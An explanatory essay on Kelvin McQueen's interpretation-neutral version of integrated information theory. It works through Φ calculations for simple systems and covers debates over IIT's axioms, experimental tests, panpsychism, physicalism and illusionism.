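# Kelvin McQueen's "Interpretation-Neutral Integrated Information Theory" and IIT's dependence on physics

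## What is integrated information theory, and what is McQueen's version neutral about?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. It holds that how conscious a physical system is and what it experiences depend on how the system's parts act on one another. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how far the causal structure of the whole exceeds that of its parts taken separately. "Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it.

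Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher at Chapman University in California, posted *Interpretation-Neutral Integrated Information Theory* as a preprint in December 2018 and published it in 2019 in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (volume 26, issue 1–2, pages 76–106). He argues that people usually state IIT together with two controversial doctrines, one about what justifies the theory and one about what consciousness is. In his view, we should drop both doctrines but keep IIT, because it can be formulated without them.

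The interpretations in the title are interpretations of IIT, and McQueen's neutrality concerns the philosophy that surrounds the theory. The article uses quantum mechanics as a comparison. A reader could easily take the title to mean interpretations of quantum mechanics, because "interpretation" is a standard term in that field and McQueen works on it too (Chapman University's *Dr Kelvin McQueen* page lists him as an affiliate of its Institute for Quantum Studies).

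The issue was largely a debate about IIT, which is the subject of eight of the ten articles listed by the publisher, Imprint Academic. In one of them, *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, Pautz (2019) complains that IIT's proponents have left so many basic questions open that nobody yet has a clear theory to judge true or false. McQueen's proposal bears on that complaint because it amounts to separating what belongs to the theory from what its founders added.

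### Axioms and postulates

Supporters of IIT start from experience. They list axioms, which are features that they think every experience evidently has and that anyone can confirm by introspection. For each axiom, they then give a postulate, a condition that a physical system must meet to be conscious. The table follows the worked introduction to IIT that opens *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, a second paper McQueen published in the same journal in 2019. He based his list of axioms on papers from the mid-2010s by Tononi and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Christof Koch.

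| Name | Axiom: a claim about every experience | Postulate: a condition on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic existence | It exists independently of any outside stimulus, as hallucinations illustrate, and its subject cannot doubt it. | The system must have causal power over itself. Its internal structure must make some future states likelier than chance. |
| Composition | It has structure. An experience of a blue book includes blue, a rectangle and so on. | The system must have parts with causal power inside the system. |
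| Information | It is the experience it is partly by differing from others. Seeing a blue wall is not seeing a green one. | The system's causal structure must distinguish its state at one time from its states at other times. |
| Integration | It is unified. Seeing a blue book is not seeing a colourless book-shape plus some disembodied blue. | The system's causal structure must not reduce to a simple sum of its parts' causal structures. |
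| Exclusion | It is definite. It has just the content it has and flows at just the speed it flows. | Only one set of elements counts, the set with the maximum Φ. |

Critics dispute both the axioms and the step from each axiom to its postulate. The postulates are conditions on physical systems, and a small example shows how they work.

### The dyad

In a system of two units, A and B, each unit is either on (1) or off (0) and copies the other's state at every step. McQueen pictures them as two neurons. The pair, called a dyad, has four possible states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If A is on and B is off, then one step later A will certainly be off and B will be on.

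Information in IIT is a matter of ruling possibilities out. Without the present state to go on, all four next states are open. Given the present state, only one is. Taking logarithms to base 2 expresses the difference in bits:

I(AB) = log₂(4) − log₂(1) = 2 − 0 = 2

Now ignore the connections and treat each unit as if it stood alone. A's next state depends entirely on B, so A's present state leaves both of A's own next states open, and I(A) = log₂(2) − log₂(2) = 0. The same goes for B. Φ is what remains of the whole's information after one subtracts the information in the parts:

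Φ(AB) = I(AB) − (I(A) + I(B)) = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2

The dyad's present state affects its future only through the connections between its two parts. According to IIT, the dyad therefore has two units of consciousness if it is isolated. This is far less than the human cerebrum, for which McQueen mentions estimates of about one billion.

McQueen deliberately simplifies the full calculation, which also measures how far the present state constrains the system's past and takes the smaller of the two results. His arithmetic comes from IIT 2.0, an early version of the theory, and later versions give different values for the same dyad. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, calculate a Φ of 1 under IIT 3.0, while McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, calculate 4 under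 IIT 4.0. The figure of 2 therefore has no significance of its own, but Φ is above zero in all three versions.

Φ also doesn't determine what an experience is like. Chalmers and McQueen imagine someone looking at a screen that shows either green or blue. The two experiences differ, but there is no reason to expect Φ to differ. IIT represents the content of experience with a separate mathematical object, a "shape" in an abstract space, which records how the parts of the system constrain its past and future states. In principle, a researcher who knew the state of a person's brain could work out the shape and use it to predict the quality of the experience. Testing such predictions would be a far stricter test of the theory than checking whether Φ falls when people lose consciousness.

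### Exclusion and the split brain

A positive Φ is not enough for consciousness. By Chalmers and McQueen's exclusion rule, a system is conscious if and only if its Φ is higher than that of any system inside it and any system it is inside. (Their appendix widens the comparison to every system that shares an element with it.) McQueen's dyad could therefore have a Φ of 2 and not be conscious, if it belonged to a larger system with a Φ above 2. It would then only contribute to the larger system's consciousness. A more complicated system with a Φ of 2 might also contain a part with a Φ above 2, and then only that part would be conscious. Oddly, two dyads with exactly the same internal workings can differ in consciousness because of what each is connected to.

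McQueen illustrates the rule with patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. Let one dyad, AB, stand for the left hemisphere and another, CD, for the right, with no connections between them. Each has a Φ of 2, as before. The four units together have sixteen possible states, and the present state again leaves only one successor, so I(ABCD) = log₂(16) − log₂(1) = 4. Subtract what the two halves contain separately:

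Φ(ABCD) = I(ABCD) − (I(AB) + I(CD)) = 4 − (2 + 2) = 0

The brain as a whole would need a Φ above 2 to be conscious, but its Φ is zero, so only the individual hemispheres are conscious.

The result of this subtraction depends on how the system is divided. If the four units were divided into four single ones, each with zero information about its own future, the result would be 4 instead of 0. IIT avoids this by measuring Φ across the division that makes the least difference. Here that is the division the surgeons made, which makes no difference.

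Before the operation, McQueen says, the whole has a higher Φ than either hemisphere, so there is a single mind. He gives no figures for that case, but the same simplified arithmetic shows how it can arise. In a ring of four units, each copying its neighbour on one side, the present state completely fixes the next, which makes 4 bits. A pair of neighbours taken alone has only 1 bit, because one of the two copies a unit outside the pair. Cutting the ring into two such pairs therefore loses 4 − (1 + 1) = 2 bits, and no other cut loses less. The ring has a Φ of 2 and no smaller group within it has more than 1, so under exclusion only the ring is conscious.

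Supporters cite the split brain and the cerebellum as evidence for IIT. The cerebellum has far more neurons than the cerebrum but much less integration among them, and it seems to contribute nothing to consciousness. The split-brain case is slightly weaker evidence than it looks because, as McQueen points out, IIT's explanation assumes that the surgery produces two streams of consciousness. The philosopher Tim Bayne describes this as the received view but challenges it.

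### The orthodox interpretation

These calculations don't depend on why one should believe the postulates or on what consciousness ultimately is. Tononi and his colleagues have answered both questions, and McQueen calls their answers the orthodox interpretation of IIT.

The orthodox justification for IIT is the axiomatic method, which McQueen describes as making the theory "derived from, justified by, and beholden to" the axioms. These commitments are separate, since a scientist might get the idea for a theory by reflecting on experience and then defend it purely by experiment. The orthodox view is stronger because it also uses the axioms to justify the theory. Tononi (2015), in *Integrated information theory*, describes the theory as identifying the essential properties of consciousness and inferring from them what physical systems must be like to account for it. The 2014 paper that introduced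 IIT 3.0, which McQueen quotes in his illusionist paper, even describes the axioms as truths that "cannot be doubted and do not need proof".

The orthodox interpretation of IIT takes consciousness to be what panpsychism says it is, which McQueen defines as fundamental, intrinsic and pervasive. Consciousness is fundamental if it is a basic feature of nature, like mass or charge, and can't be built up from anything deeper. It is intrinsic if a system has it independently of anything outside the system. It is pervasive if it is found throughout nature, including in very simple things, as the dyad would suggest.

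Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, another article in the same issue, interpret IIT in much the same way. On their reading, consciousness is a fundamental property of physical systems, independent of any observer, and Φ is identical to its quantity. They point out that a fundamental quantity should always be defined and should not have rival formulas that fit the axioms equally well.

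"Orthodox" is McQueen's label, and the theory's founders have not always held the view it names. In the illusionist paper, McQueen says that Tononi and Koch advocate a form of panpsychism in some places and identify consciousness with patterns of integrated information in others. He counts the second position as physicalism (the view that consciousness is nothing over and above the physical) and thinks it is inconsistent with the first. If he is right, even the founders have not derived a single account of consciousness from their mathematics, which makes it more plausible that the mathematics does not imply one.

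Without the axiomatic method and panpsychism, IIT consists roughly of a set of physical conditions (the last column of the table), a quantity, a rule for picking out which systems count, and the claim that consciousness goes with those systems. "Goes with" is deliberately vague, and Chalmers and McQueen give two ways of making it precise. A materialist can say that consciousness is the property of having integrated information above some threshold. A property dualist, who takes consciousness to be a further property beyond the physical ones, can say that a law of nature connects the two, much as a Newtonian law connects a mass with its gravitational field. Both would calculate the same Φ for the dyad. In the 2019 article, McQueen defends other ways of justifying IIT and argues that the neutral formulation is consistent with several physicalist accounts of consciousness, even illusionism,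 which holds that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist.

### The comparison with quantum mechanics

People can use quantum mechanics without agreeing on what it means. The theory describes a physical system with a wave function, which may assign a particle a superposition, or combination, of several positions at once. Yet measuring the particle's position always gives a single result. Under the textbook rules, the wave function evolves smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation until a measurement, when it collapses at random into a definite state. As Chalmers and McQueen explain, these rules are the standard basis for predictions but are less popular as an account of reality, because "measurement" seems too vague and too human a notion to appear in a basic law.

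The rival accounts disagree about whether collapse happens and what causes it. On the many-worlds interpretation, collapse never happens, and every outcome occurs in some world. Hidden-variable theories also have no collapse. In spontaneous-collapse theories, collapse happens without needing a measurement to trigger it. On a view associated with the physicist Eugene Wigner, consciousness causes collapse.

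McQueen notes "instructive connections" between interpretations of IIT and interpretations of quantum mechanics. Each theory has a body of mathematics and a separate dispute about what the mathematics describes. Someone who mistook the many-worlds interpretation for quantum mechanics itself might reject quantum mechanics because of the parallel worlds. If McQueen is right that IIT can be separated from panpsychism, a person who rejects IIT because panpsychism seems absurd to them would be making the same mistake.

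McQueen has connected IIT to quantum mechanics much more directly in a paper with David Chalmers. They try to make Wigner's idea precise by letting integrated information determine when collapse happens, which makes IIT part of one particular interpretation of quantum mechanics. The 2019 article has a different purpose, but it does touch on physics at one point. Chalmers and McQueen cite page 97 of it when they note that Φ may be undefined for things as light as electrons.

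The comparison with quantum mechanics fits panpsychism better than it fits the axiomatic method. Panpsychism, like an interpretation of quantum mechanics, is mainly an account of what the world is like. The axiomatic method is an account of why anyone should accept IIT. Physicists have no comparable dispute about quantum mechanics, because they accept it for its predictions, whatever they think it describes. IIT doesn't have that kind of support. Chalmers and McQueen call its experimental support "somewhat limited to date" and attribute this partly to the difficulty of measuring and calculating Φ in living things. Its mathematics is also less settled than that of quantum mechanics, as the dyad's three different values of Φ show.

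## Can IIT be justified without its axioms?

IIT has limited experimental support, so its founders rely heavily on the axiomatic method, in which they argue from introspection to axioms, then to postulates, and finally to Φ. If every step were sound, a person could work out what makes a physical system conscious by reflecting on their own experience, and experiments would only confirm the answer.

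In *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018), the philosopher Tim Bayne sets out two conditions that an IIT axiom must meet. It must be self-evident to anyone who understands it and thinks about it seriously, and it must hold for every possible experience, including those of infants, other animals and machines. Bayne notes that IIT's founders treat other evidence, such as the contrast between cerebrum and cerebellum, as secondary. He finds that reasonable on their own terms, since a theory that followed from self-evident truths would need little other support.

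### Where critics say the chain breaks

In his illusionist paper, McQueen lists four problems. Three concern the axioms, and the fourth concerns the step from axioms to postulates.

Some axioms are unclear. The axiom of intrinsic existence combines a claim about what experience is (an intrinsic property) with a claim about how we know it (with certainty), and philosophers dispute what "intrinsic" means.

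McQueen argues that the axioms may also be inaccurate, because they are introspective judgements and people make mistakes about their own experience. For example, most people judge that their visual field is blurry only at its outer edges. They change their minds when they stare at a point straight ahead, slowly bring a playing card towards it and try to name the card before it gets there.

Even if all five axioms are true, the list may be incomplete. A missing axiom could mean a missing postulate, and IIT would then count too many systems as conscious. McQueen thinks the dyad, a system of two units that copy each other, gives some reason to suspect this. The dyad satisfies every postulate if nothing else interacts with it, and it is reasonable to doubt that this is enough for consciousness.

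McQueen illustrates the fourth problem with the information axiom and its postulate. The axiom is about ruling out other experiences the person might be having now, whereas the postulate is about ruling out past and future states, as the dyad's present state does. It isn't clear why the axiom should support a postulate about a different kind of possibility.

Bayne asks what kind of step leads from the axioms to the postulates. Supporters of IIT write of "deriving" the postulates or "translating" the axioms into them, which suggests a deduction like those in Euclid's geometry, and a deduction can't have gaps. The step might instead be an inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees wet streets and concludes that it rained. Bayne considers this far more plausible, but supporters would then have to show that their postulates explain the axioms better than rival accounts do, and he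 finds no attempt to do so.

The last step, from the axioms to a formula for Φ, is also underdetermined. IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0 both start from five axioms, but the dyad has a Φ of 1 in IIT 3.0 and 4 in IIT 4.0. IIT's developers consider the later version a more accurate expression of the axioms. If so, starting from the axioms didn't keep them from arriving at the wrong formula the first time.

### Bayne's dilemma

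Bayne's main argument is that none of IIT's five axioms has a reading that is both self-evident and strong enough to count against even one serious theory of consciousness. He goes through all five, and integration is a good one to follow because Φ is supposed to measure it.

The axiom of integration holds that experience is unified. On one reading, any two experiences a person has at the same time combine into something more than the pair. Seeing the word "SONO", for example, is more than seeing "SO" beside "NO". But a person can hear birdsong while feeling a dull pain in their calves, and the two don't combine in this way. And people with associative agnosia see the parts and features of an object without being able to put them together.

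On a stronger reading, no part of an experience could exist without the others. The pain would then require the birdsong, and two people could not share any experience unless they shared all of them. Scientists who study shape perception assume the opposite when they compare subjects in different moods.

A third reading is that no experience is built from simpler ones. Bayne has defended a restricted form of this view, but he denies that it is self-evident. Someone who thinks experiences have building blocks can agree with him about everything introspection reveals and disagree only about what underlies it.

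Bayne accepts that human experience is typically unified in several ways and that a theory should explain why. He counts it in IIT's favour that the theory seems to have a natural explanation. This support is evidential and doesn't need an axiom.

In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch replied that Bayne gives too much weight to disagreement. Many philosophers who reject an axiom do so for theoretical reasons, and the axiom could still be self-evident to anyone relying on introspection alone. She grants that people can misjudge their own experience, and suggests that experiments could help settle disagreements, because confirming a postulate would also support the axiom behind it. This is a good defence of using axioms, but it makes them subject to experimental testing, which is much of what McQueen wants.

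Tononi and the neurologist Melanie Boly concede less in their 2025 overview of IIT. They maintain that the axioms are "irrefutably true of every conceivable experience" and invite readers to imagine an exception. They argue that someone who imagines a flash and a bang as independent parts of an experience has imagined a "flashbang", which is a single whole. The same reasoning would make Bayne's birdsong and pain one experience. This answers his counterexample but supports his dilemma. If any combination counts as a whole, the axiom rules out nothing a person could experience, and it is hard to see how it could favour one physical theory over another.

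Tononi and Boly have a broader reason for starting from experience. Neuroscience can explain how a brain recognises faces or makes decisions, but nobody would suspect from such explanations that the brain's owner feels anything. We know that only because we are conscious ourselves. They conclude that a theory has to begin with consciousness and look for a physical account of it, instead of beginning with the brain and trying to derive consciousness from it. McQueen agrees that this is the way to look for a theory, but objects to using the same reflections as proof. A theory can be required to explain experience even if our descriptions of experience are fallible.

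### The postulates as hypotheses

McQueen's neutral formulation keeps IIT's claims about which systems are conscious without requiring that they be derived from axioms. In the 2019 article, he defends "more plausible non-axiomatic epistemologies", meaning other accounts of why we should believe IIT.

McQueen sketches one such account in the illusionist paper. It begins with evidence observable from outside, such as the contrast between the cerebrum and the cerebellum, which suggests that consciousness depends on some kind of complexity. Reflection on experience then helps to narrow down which kind, and points towards integrated information. The last support comes from experiments, especially those that try to predict what a person is experiencing from patterns of integrated information in the brain. McQueen cites early work of this sort but warns against overstating it.

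On this account the postulates are hypotheses, and researchers can revise them one at a time. If they found good evidence that two overlapping systems in the same brain were both conscious, the exclusion postulate would be false. A defender of the neutral formulation could drop it and keep the integration postulate, but a defender of the axioms would have to explain how a self-evident truth had led to a false postulate.

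Bayne's own alternative is similar. He would treat consciousness as a natural kind, like gold or hepatitis. Doctors first identified hepatitis by a cluster of symptoms, then found viruses that explained why the symptoms occur together, and can now test for the viruses directly. Researchers could start from the signs of consciousness and look for a mechanism behind them, and Bayne sees no reason why that mechanism couldn't involve integrated information. Another contributor to the symposium, the philosopher Colin Klein, would keep the axioms but treat them as the definition of a mathematical model. Whether real brains fit the model would then be a separate question, and he thinks that connecting IIT's models to brain data has always been the theory's weak point.

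### What would single out one formula?

If the axioms don't determine the formula for Φ, the evidence has to. How hard this is depends on how much of IIT one wants to keep. Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, distinguish two versions. On the weak version, which they call Empirical IIT, measures of integrated information are useful markers of whether someone is conscious (awake or dreaming, say) or not (in a coma or under anaesthesia). On the strong version, Fundamental IIT, consciousness is identical with integrated information.

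Choosing a formula is straightforward in principle for weak IIT, because the best one is whichever sorts people most accurately. Michel and Lau think the weak version is scientifically plausible and has a fair amount of support. They deny that this support carries over to the strong version, for several reasons:

- Exact calculations of Φ are impractical for real brains, so researchers use approximations. These can disagree, and the same data may count for or against the strong version depending on which one they choose.
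- People who are awake differ from people who are unconscious in many mental abilities, and the measures might be tracking those abilities.
- Rival theories can explain the same results. According to global workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it to many specialised systems. If broadcasting works best in a highly complex network, complexity would accompany consciousness on that theory too.

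McQueen's version is more ambitious than weak IIT. It makes no identity claim, but it connects consciousness with Φ in every physical system, so it needs the right formula and not just a useful one. Tests of what people experience should help identify that formula more than tests of whether they are conscious, because two formulas could both imply that someone is awake but differ in what they imply about what that person sees.

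Even very good human data might not be enough. Mørch points out that we can check the postulates only in people who can respond and in animals fairly similar to us. She doubts that this is an adequate basis for conclusions about artificial intelligence or very different animals, and thinks axioms could strengthen the case. The dyad is an extreme example because it can't report anything, and two formulas that fit every human brain equally well might give different results for it. A defender of the neutral formulation could choose the simplest formula that fits, as scientists usually do when they extend a law beyond the cases they have tested. But the philosopher Niccolò Negro argues that experiment-led approaches can't yet establish which model of consciousness is best, even for the cases we can study. Without axioms, then, we should be much less confident about the dyad than about people.

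### Pictures that look the same

McQueen has helped devise a test of the kind his approach calls for. Hopkins and McQueen (2021), in *Filled/non-filled pairs*, use illusions in which the brain adds something that isn't in the image. In one, a ring of petals points towards an empty centre, which looks brighter than the background although it is equally bright. They make a second picture by adding a patch of real brightness that matches the illusory one. If the match is right, the pictures look identical, but the brain fills in the brightness only for the first. A small behavioural experiment gave preliminary evidence that such pairs can be tuned to individual viewers.

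Their case against IIT also depends on earlier brain research. Filling-in seems to rely more on feedback (signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones) than ordinary vision does. In one study of monkeys, the early visual cortex began to respond to real edges after about 70 milliseconds and to a filled-in figure after about 100, partly in layers that receive feedback. More feedback generally means a higher Φ. According to IIT, experiences that are exactly alike must have the same Φ, but the two pictures seem to produce identical experiences with different values of Φ.

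Hopkins and McQueen say that they have not refuted IIT. They infer the difference in Φ from other people's studies, and a supporter has several possible replies, including two that experiments could check. The real patch may not stop the brain from filling in, or the extra feedback may happen outside the system with the highest Φ and so contribute nothing to consciousness.

A supporter could also say that the experiences differ in a way that introspection misses. This is hard to accept for anyone who relies on introspection for the axioms. It is also a problem, though seemingly a smaller one, for a defender of the neutral formulation. Most evidence about experience comes from people's reports, and if those reports miss substantial differences, they are less useful for choosing between formulas.

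### The test against global workspace theory

The largest direct test of IIT so far is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*. Leading supporters of both theories, among them Tononi and Koch for IIT and Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace theory, worked with neutral researchers to agree in advance on the experiments, the rival predictions and what each outcome would mean. The team showed 256 people clearly visible stimuli for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with scanners and, in some cases, electrodes inside the skull.

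Supporters of IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the stimulus. Ferrante and colleagues found no such lasting synchronisation, which they say contradicts IIT's claim that the network's connectivity specifies consciousness. Supporters of the workspace theory expected a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the stimulus disappeared, but this was also generally missing. IIT's supporters count two other predictions as successes: the back of the cortex carried the most information about what people saw, and it stayed active while they saw it.

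A defender of the neutral formulation should take a failed prediction seriously, but it's unclear what to revise in this case, because the fault could lie in a postulate, in the assumption about which part of the brain matters, or in the way the team measured synchronisation. The result also doesn't help in choosing between formulas, because the predictions concerned patterns of brain activity and not values of Φ. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper, the team declined to give a verdict on either theory, and the more important lesson is about the limits of the measurements. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have since published plans for further tests in mice and non-human primates.

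### Is IIT testable at all?

Some researchers think such experiments don't address the main problem with IIT. More than 100 academics have accused the theory of being pseudoscience, and Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examine that charge critically in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that IIT's core claims are untestable. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues reply in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that IIT accounts for consciousness in "objective, testable terms". They see the accusation as a sign of a crisis in the dominant view, which explains consciousness by what a system computes or does.

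Who is right depends on which claims one counts as the core of IIT. The prediction about synchronisation was clearly testable, since it failed. Other claims are much harder to test. Michel and Lau report that supporters of IIT have accepted that even a set of inactive logic gates would be conscious. Nobody can check this through reports of experience, because neither the gates nor a person whose neurons had all fallen silent could give one.

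Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a more general difficulty in 2019, which Hopkins and McQueen discuss. In theory, a network without feedback can match the output of any network with feedback for every input. The two would behave identically in every experiment and give the same reports about their experience. Yet on Doerig's reading of IIT, only the network with feedback would be conscious. One answer is that nobody could rebuild a human cortex without feedback, because it would typically take far more neurons. Hopkins and McQueen suggest that their pairs of pictures may offer a partial version of this comparison within an ordinary brain, where researchers can measure the difference in feedback.

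## Can a physicalist accept IIT, and how was the proposal received?

Besides the axiomatic method, the orthodox interpretation of IIT includes panpsychism. People usually read IIT as panpsychist because even very simple things can have a positive Φ. Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, uses Koch's example of the three quarks in a proton or neutron, which never occur alone and together form a tiny integrated system. Mørch counts a view as panpsychist if every physical thing is conscious as a whole, consists of conscious parts or belongs to a larger conscious whole. A table isn't conscious as a whole, so it would qualify only through its particles. She thinks IIT strongly suggests panpsychism but does not entail it, partly because it's unclear how to calculate Φ for a lone electron.

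McQueen's more demanding definition of panpsychism requires consciousness to be fundamental, intrinsic and pervasive. IIT's mathematics supports these claims to very different degrees.

It supports pervasiveness best, because an isolated dyad has a positive Φ whatever one thinks consciousness is. A reader who finds conscious dyads absurd will therefore have the same objection to the neutral formulation. Someone who kept the postulates and identified consciousness with integrated information would hold what Mørch calls physicalist panpsychism, the view that consciousness is an ordinary physical property found everywhere.

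It is less clear whether consciousness is intrinsic, because under exclusion two identical pairs of units can differ in consciousness. Fallon and Blackmon (2021), in *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution*, describe a case in which even the incoming signals are the same. One pair is inside a larger group with a higher Φ. An exact duplicate is outside any such group, and simple independent devices send it the signals that the original receives from its neighbours. Both pairs go through the same states, but only the duplicate is conscious, and this difference is due entirely to their surroundings.

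A physicalist can accept this, since physicalism requires only that two whole worlds with the same physical facts contain the same consciousness. But the result is still strange. Fallon and Blackmon point out that a change one light-second away might end a system's consciousness a second before any physical effect could reach it.

The formula doesn't make consciousness fundamental. In the 2019 article, McQueen concludes that we should reject panpsychism. In the illusionist paper, he collects technical objections to treating Φ as a fundamental quantity. For example, some proposed measures of integrated information change with the choice of coordinates, which physicists don't expect of anything fundamental. These objections matter much less if consciousness is a higher-level property of brains.

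### Was panpsychism already optional?

Pautz, writing in the same issue as McQueen, calls IIT itself "neutral on the mind–body problem" and treats this as needing little argument. Like Chalmers and McQueen, he allows that its principles could be either laws of nature or identities. Neuroscientists have long taken a similarly neutral approach. Michel and Lau say that researchers chose the term "neural correlates of consciousness" to avoid taking a position on the metaphysics, and trace that choice to a 1990 paper that Koch co-authored.

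So McQueen was partly arguing for something that others already took for granted. His proposal goes further than Pautz's remark by including illusionists, who deny that phenomenal consciousness exists. Pautz's two options both assume that it exists and leave open how it relates to the physical world. The point was also worth making at length for a practical reason, since the panpsychist reading still affects how people judge the theory. Ruan and Li (2024), in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, think IIT's panpsychist tendency has played a crucial role in the criticism it has received.

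The claim that IIT is consistent with physicalism is also fairly weak. Two views can be consistent even if neither helps to explain the other, and McQueen says in the illusionist paper that IIT combined with physicalism is "at the very least incomplete". He supports this with the example of a grid of logic gates.

### The conscious grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that very simple systems can have enormous values of Φ. McQueen uses the example of a flat grid of N identical XOR gates, which are simple electronic components that output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1. The grid has a Φ of √N, so if the human cerebrum has a Φ of one billion, a grid with a billion gates along each side would equal it, and a larger grid would exceed it. Critics such as Aaronson think this refutes IIT, but Tononi accepts the result and regards it as a discovery.

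McQueen thinks the grid also worsens the hard problem of consciousness, which is David Chalmers's name for the problem of explaining why physical processes come with experience at all. Chalmers illustrates it with zombies, imaginary physical duplicates of people that have no experience. If a zombie involves no contradiction, a complete physical description of a person doesn't imply that the person is conscious. McQueen assumes that a successful reductive explanation would have to make it plausible that the description does imply this.

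The standard reply is that zombies seem possible only because we know so little about the brain. Seventeenth-century vitalists couldn't see how matter could be alive, and the pre-Socratic philosophers couldn't have understood how heat could be a kind of motion. But we know everything relevant about the grid. It consists of one kind of gate, repeated, and we can work out exactly why its Φ is so high. We can still imagine that it feels nothing, and ignorance of how it works can't explain why.

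This is a good argument against one reply to the hard problem, but it depends on accepting IIT's claim that the grid is conscious. A physicalist who rejects that claim will see nothing to explain and conclude that the postulates are wrong or incomplete.

Pautz is less troubled by the grid, because he thinks a theory that fits the human data and is simpler than its rivals might deserve belief despite its strange consequences. He asks instead what "more conscious than a human" means. Experiences can be more or less intense, complex or precise, and people can have more or less access to them in thought and action. Tononi says that someone staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious, which rules out intensity and complexity. Precision and access are ruled out because they have upper limits and Φ does not. Until supporters of IIT say which feature of experience Φ measures, it is hard to know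 what they are claiming about the grid beyond that it has some experience.

### Phenomenal concepts and representationalism

McQueen names three physicalist positions that fit the neutral formulation. Of these, the phenomenal concepts strategy addresses the grid most directly. Its supporters hold that experiences are physical states, but we have two unrelated ways of thinking about them. In a well-known thought experiment, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen colour. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new. Supporters of the strategy would say she gains a new concept of a state she already knew under its scientific description.

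If IIT were true, that state would be a pattern of integrated information. Zombies would be conceivable because we can't derive the concept we get from having the experience from the scientific concept. The same would be true of the grid, however much we knew about it. McQueen's argument has little force against this strategy because its supporters never expected to deduce consciousness from a physical description.

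Physicalists who use this strategy, however, have to accept the identity without such a deduction. They also have to explain in physical terms why people have these special concepts. And while the strategy explains why we can't see that the grid is conscious, it gives no reason to think that it is.

According to representationalism, what an experience is like depends on what it represents. Seeing a tomato feels as it does because the experience represents something red and round in front of the viewer. Some philosophers hold the reverse, that consciousness gives mental states their content. Negro (2024), in *Consciousness and Content*, relates IIT to this dispute.

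A representationalist could use integrated information in two ways. It might be what makes a representation conscious, or the "shape" that IIT assigns to an experience might itself carry the content. The second option is difficult because the shape depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another, while many physicalists think a brain state represents red because of its links to red things in the world. Tononi and Boly openly disagree with these physicalists. They hold that the meaning of an experience is internal to it, whether the person is perceiving, imagining or dreaming, and that a stimulus merely triggers the experience.

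The first option avoids this conflict but gives up IIT's account of the quality of experience, the part that would allow the most demanding tests. It also leaves open what a grid of XOR gates represents. Some representationalists, such as Michael Tye, require that a conscious representation be available to guide belief and action. This requirement would exclude the grid, but a high Φ would then no longer be enough for consciousness.

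### Illusionist IIT

Keith Frankish, a leading defender of illusionism, thinks that experiences have no phenomenal properties. They have "quasi-phenomenal" properties, which are physical properties that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. When someone looks at a red ball, their brain is in a complex state that introspection presents as a private, indescribable redness. Illusionists have to explain why people believe in that redness, rather than how the brain produces it. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. Illusionists can also say that zombies, which lack phenomenal properties, are obviously conceivable because we are zombies.

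McQueen uses a puzzle about concepts to connect illusionism with IIT, though the two seem opposed because supporters of IIT rely on introspection and illusionists distrust it. Witches don't exist, but we can see how people acquired the concept, because women, broomsticks and pointy hats are real. If phenomenal properties don't exist at all, it's harder to see how anyone acquired a concept of them. McQueen suggests that the concept is partly accurate, and that the accurate part concerns integrated information.

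He therefore adds an "illusion axiom" to the theory, which states that experiences have quasi-phenomenal properties. He turns the five old axioms into claims about how introspection represents those properties. The integration axiom, for example, now states that introspection represents experience as unified, rather than that experience is unified. The five postulates keep their physical content but now serve as conditions for having quasi-phenomenal properties.

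McQueen keeps the postulates even though introspection may be unreliable, and he agrees that they might have looked nothing like the axioms. He proposes to trust introspection provisionally and check the result against the brain. If the brain regions that matter for consciousness turn out to be highly integrated, introspection was right about integration. An axiom based on Descartes's view that the mind is not in space would probably fail this test.

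McQueen argues that this removes the problem of the grid. The grid has a high Φ, so it has the kind of property that introspection misrepresents in us. But the grid does not introspect, so it has no illusion. There is nothing it is like to be the grid in the only sense an illusionist accepts, and the same is true of the dyad.

This is an improvement for anyone who found those verdicts absurd, but it comes mostly from the introspection requirement, which other theorists could add to their own theories to exclude simple systems in the same way. McQueen anticipates a similar complaint, that one could restate any materialist theory in illusionist terms. He replies that his version is distinctive because it solves several problems particular to IIT.

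A harder case is the network without feedback that Doerig and colleagues described. It would produce the same statements about the mystery of experience as a person, but would have no integrated information for introspection to misrepresent, so McQueen's postulates imply that it is not under the illusion. But illusionists are trying to explain why people make such judgements, and it's unclear why they should deny that a network producing the same judgements is under the illusion too. If they accept that it is, then Φ is only what human introspection happens to track, and the theory no longer applies to every physical system.

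Whether McQueen has solved the hard problem or only renamed it depends on whether illusionism is true. If it is, he has made substantial progress, because neuroscientists know how to approach the kind of task he sets them, which is to explain why people make certain judgements. If it isn't, he has left the original problem unsolved. Many people reject illusionism because they think that a pain that seems to hurt does hurt, and that an illusion of feeling would itself be a feeling.

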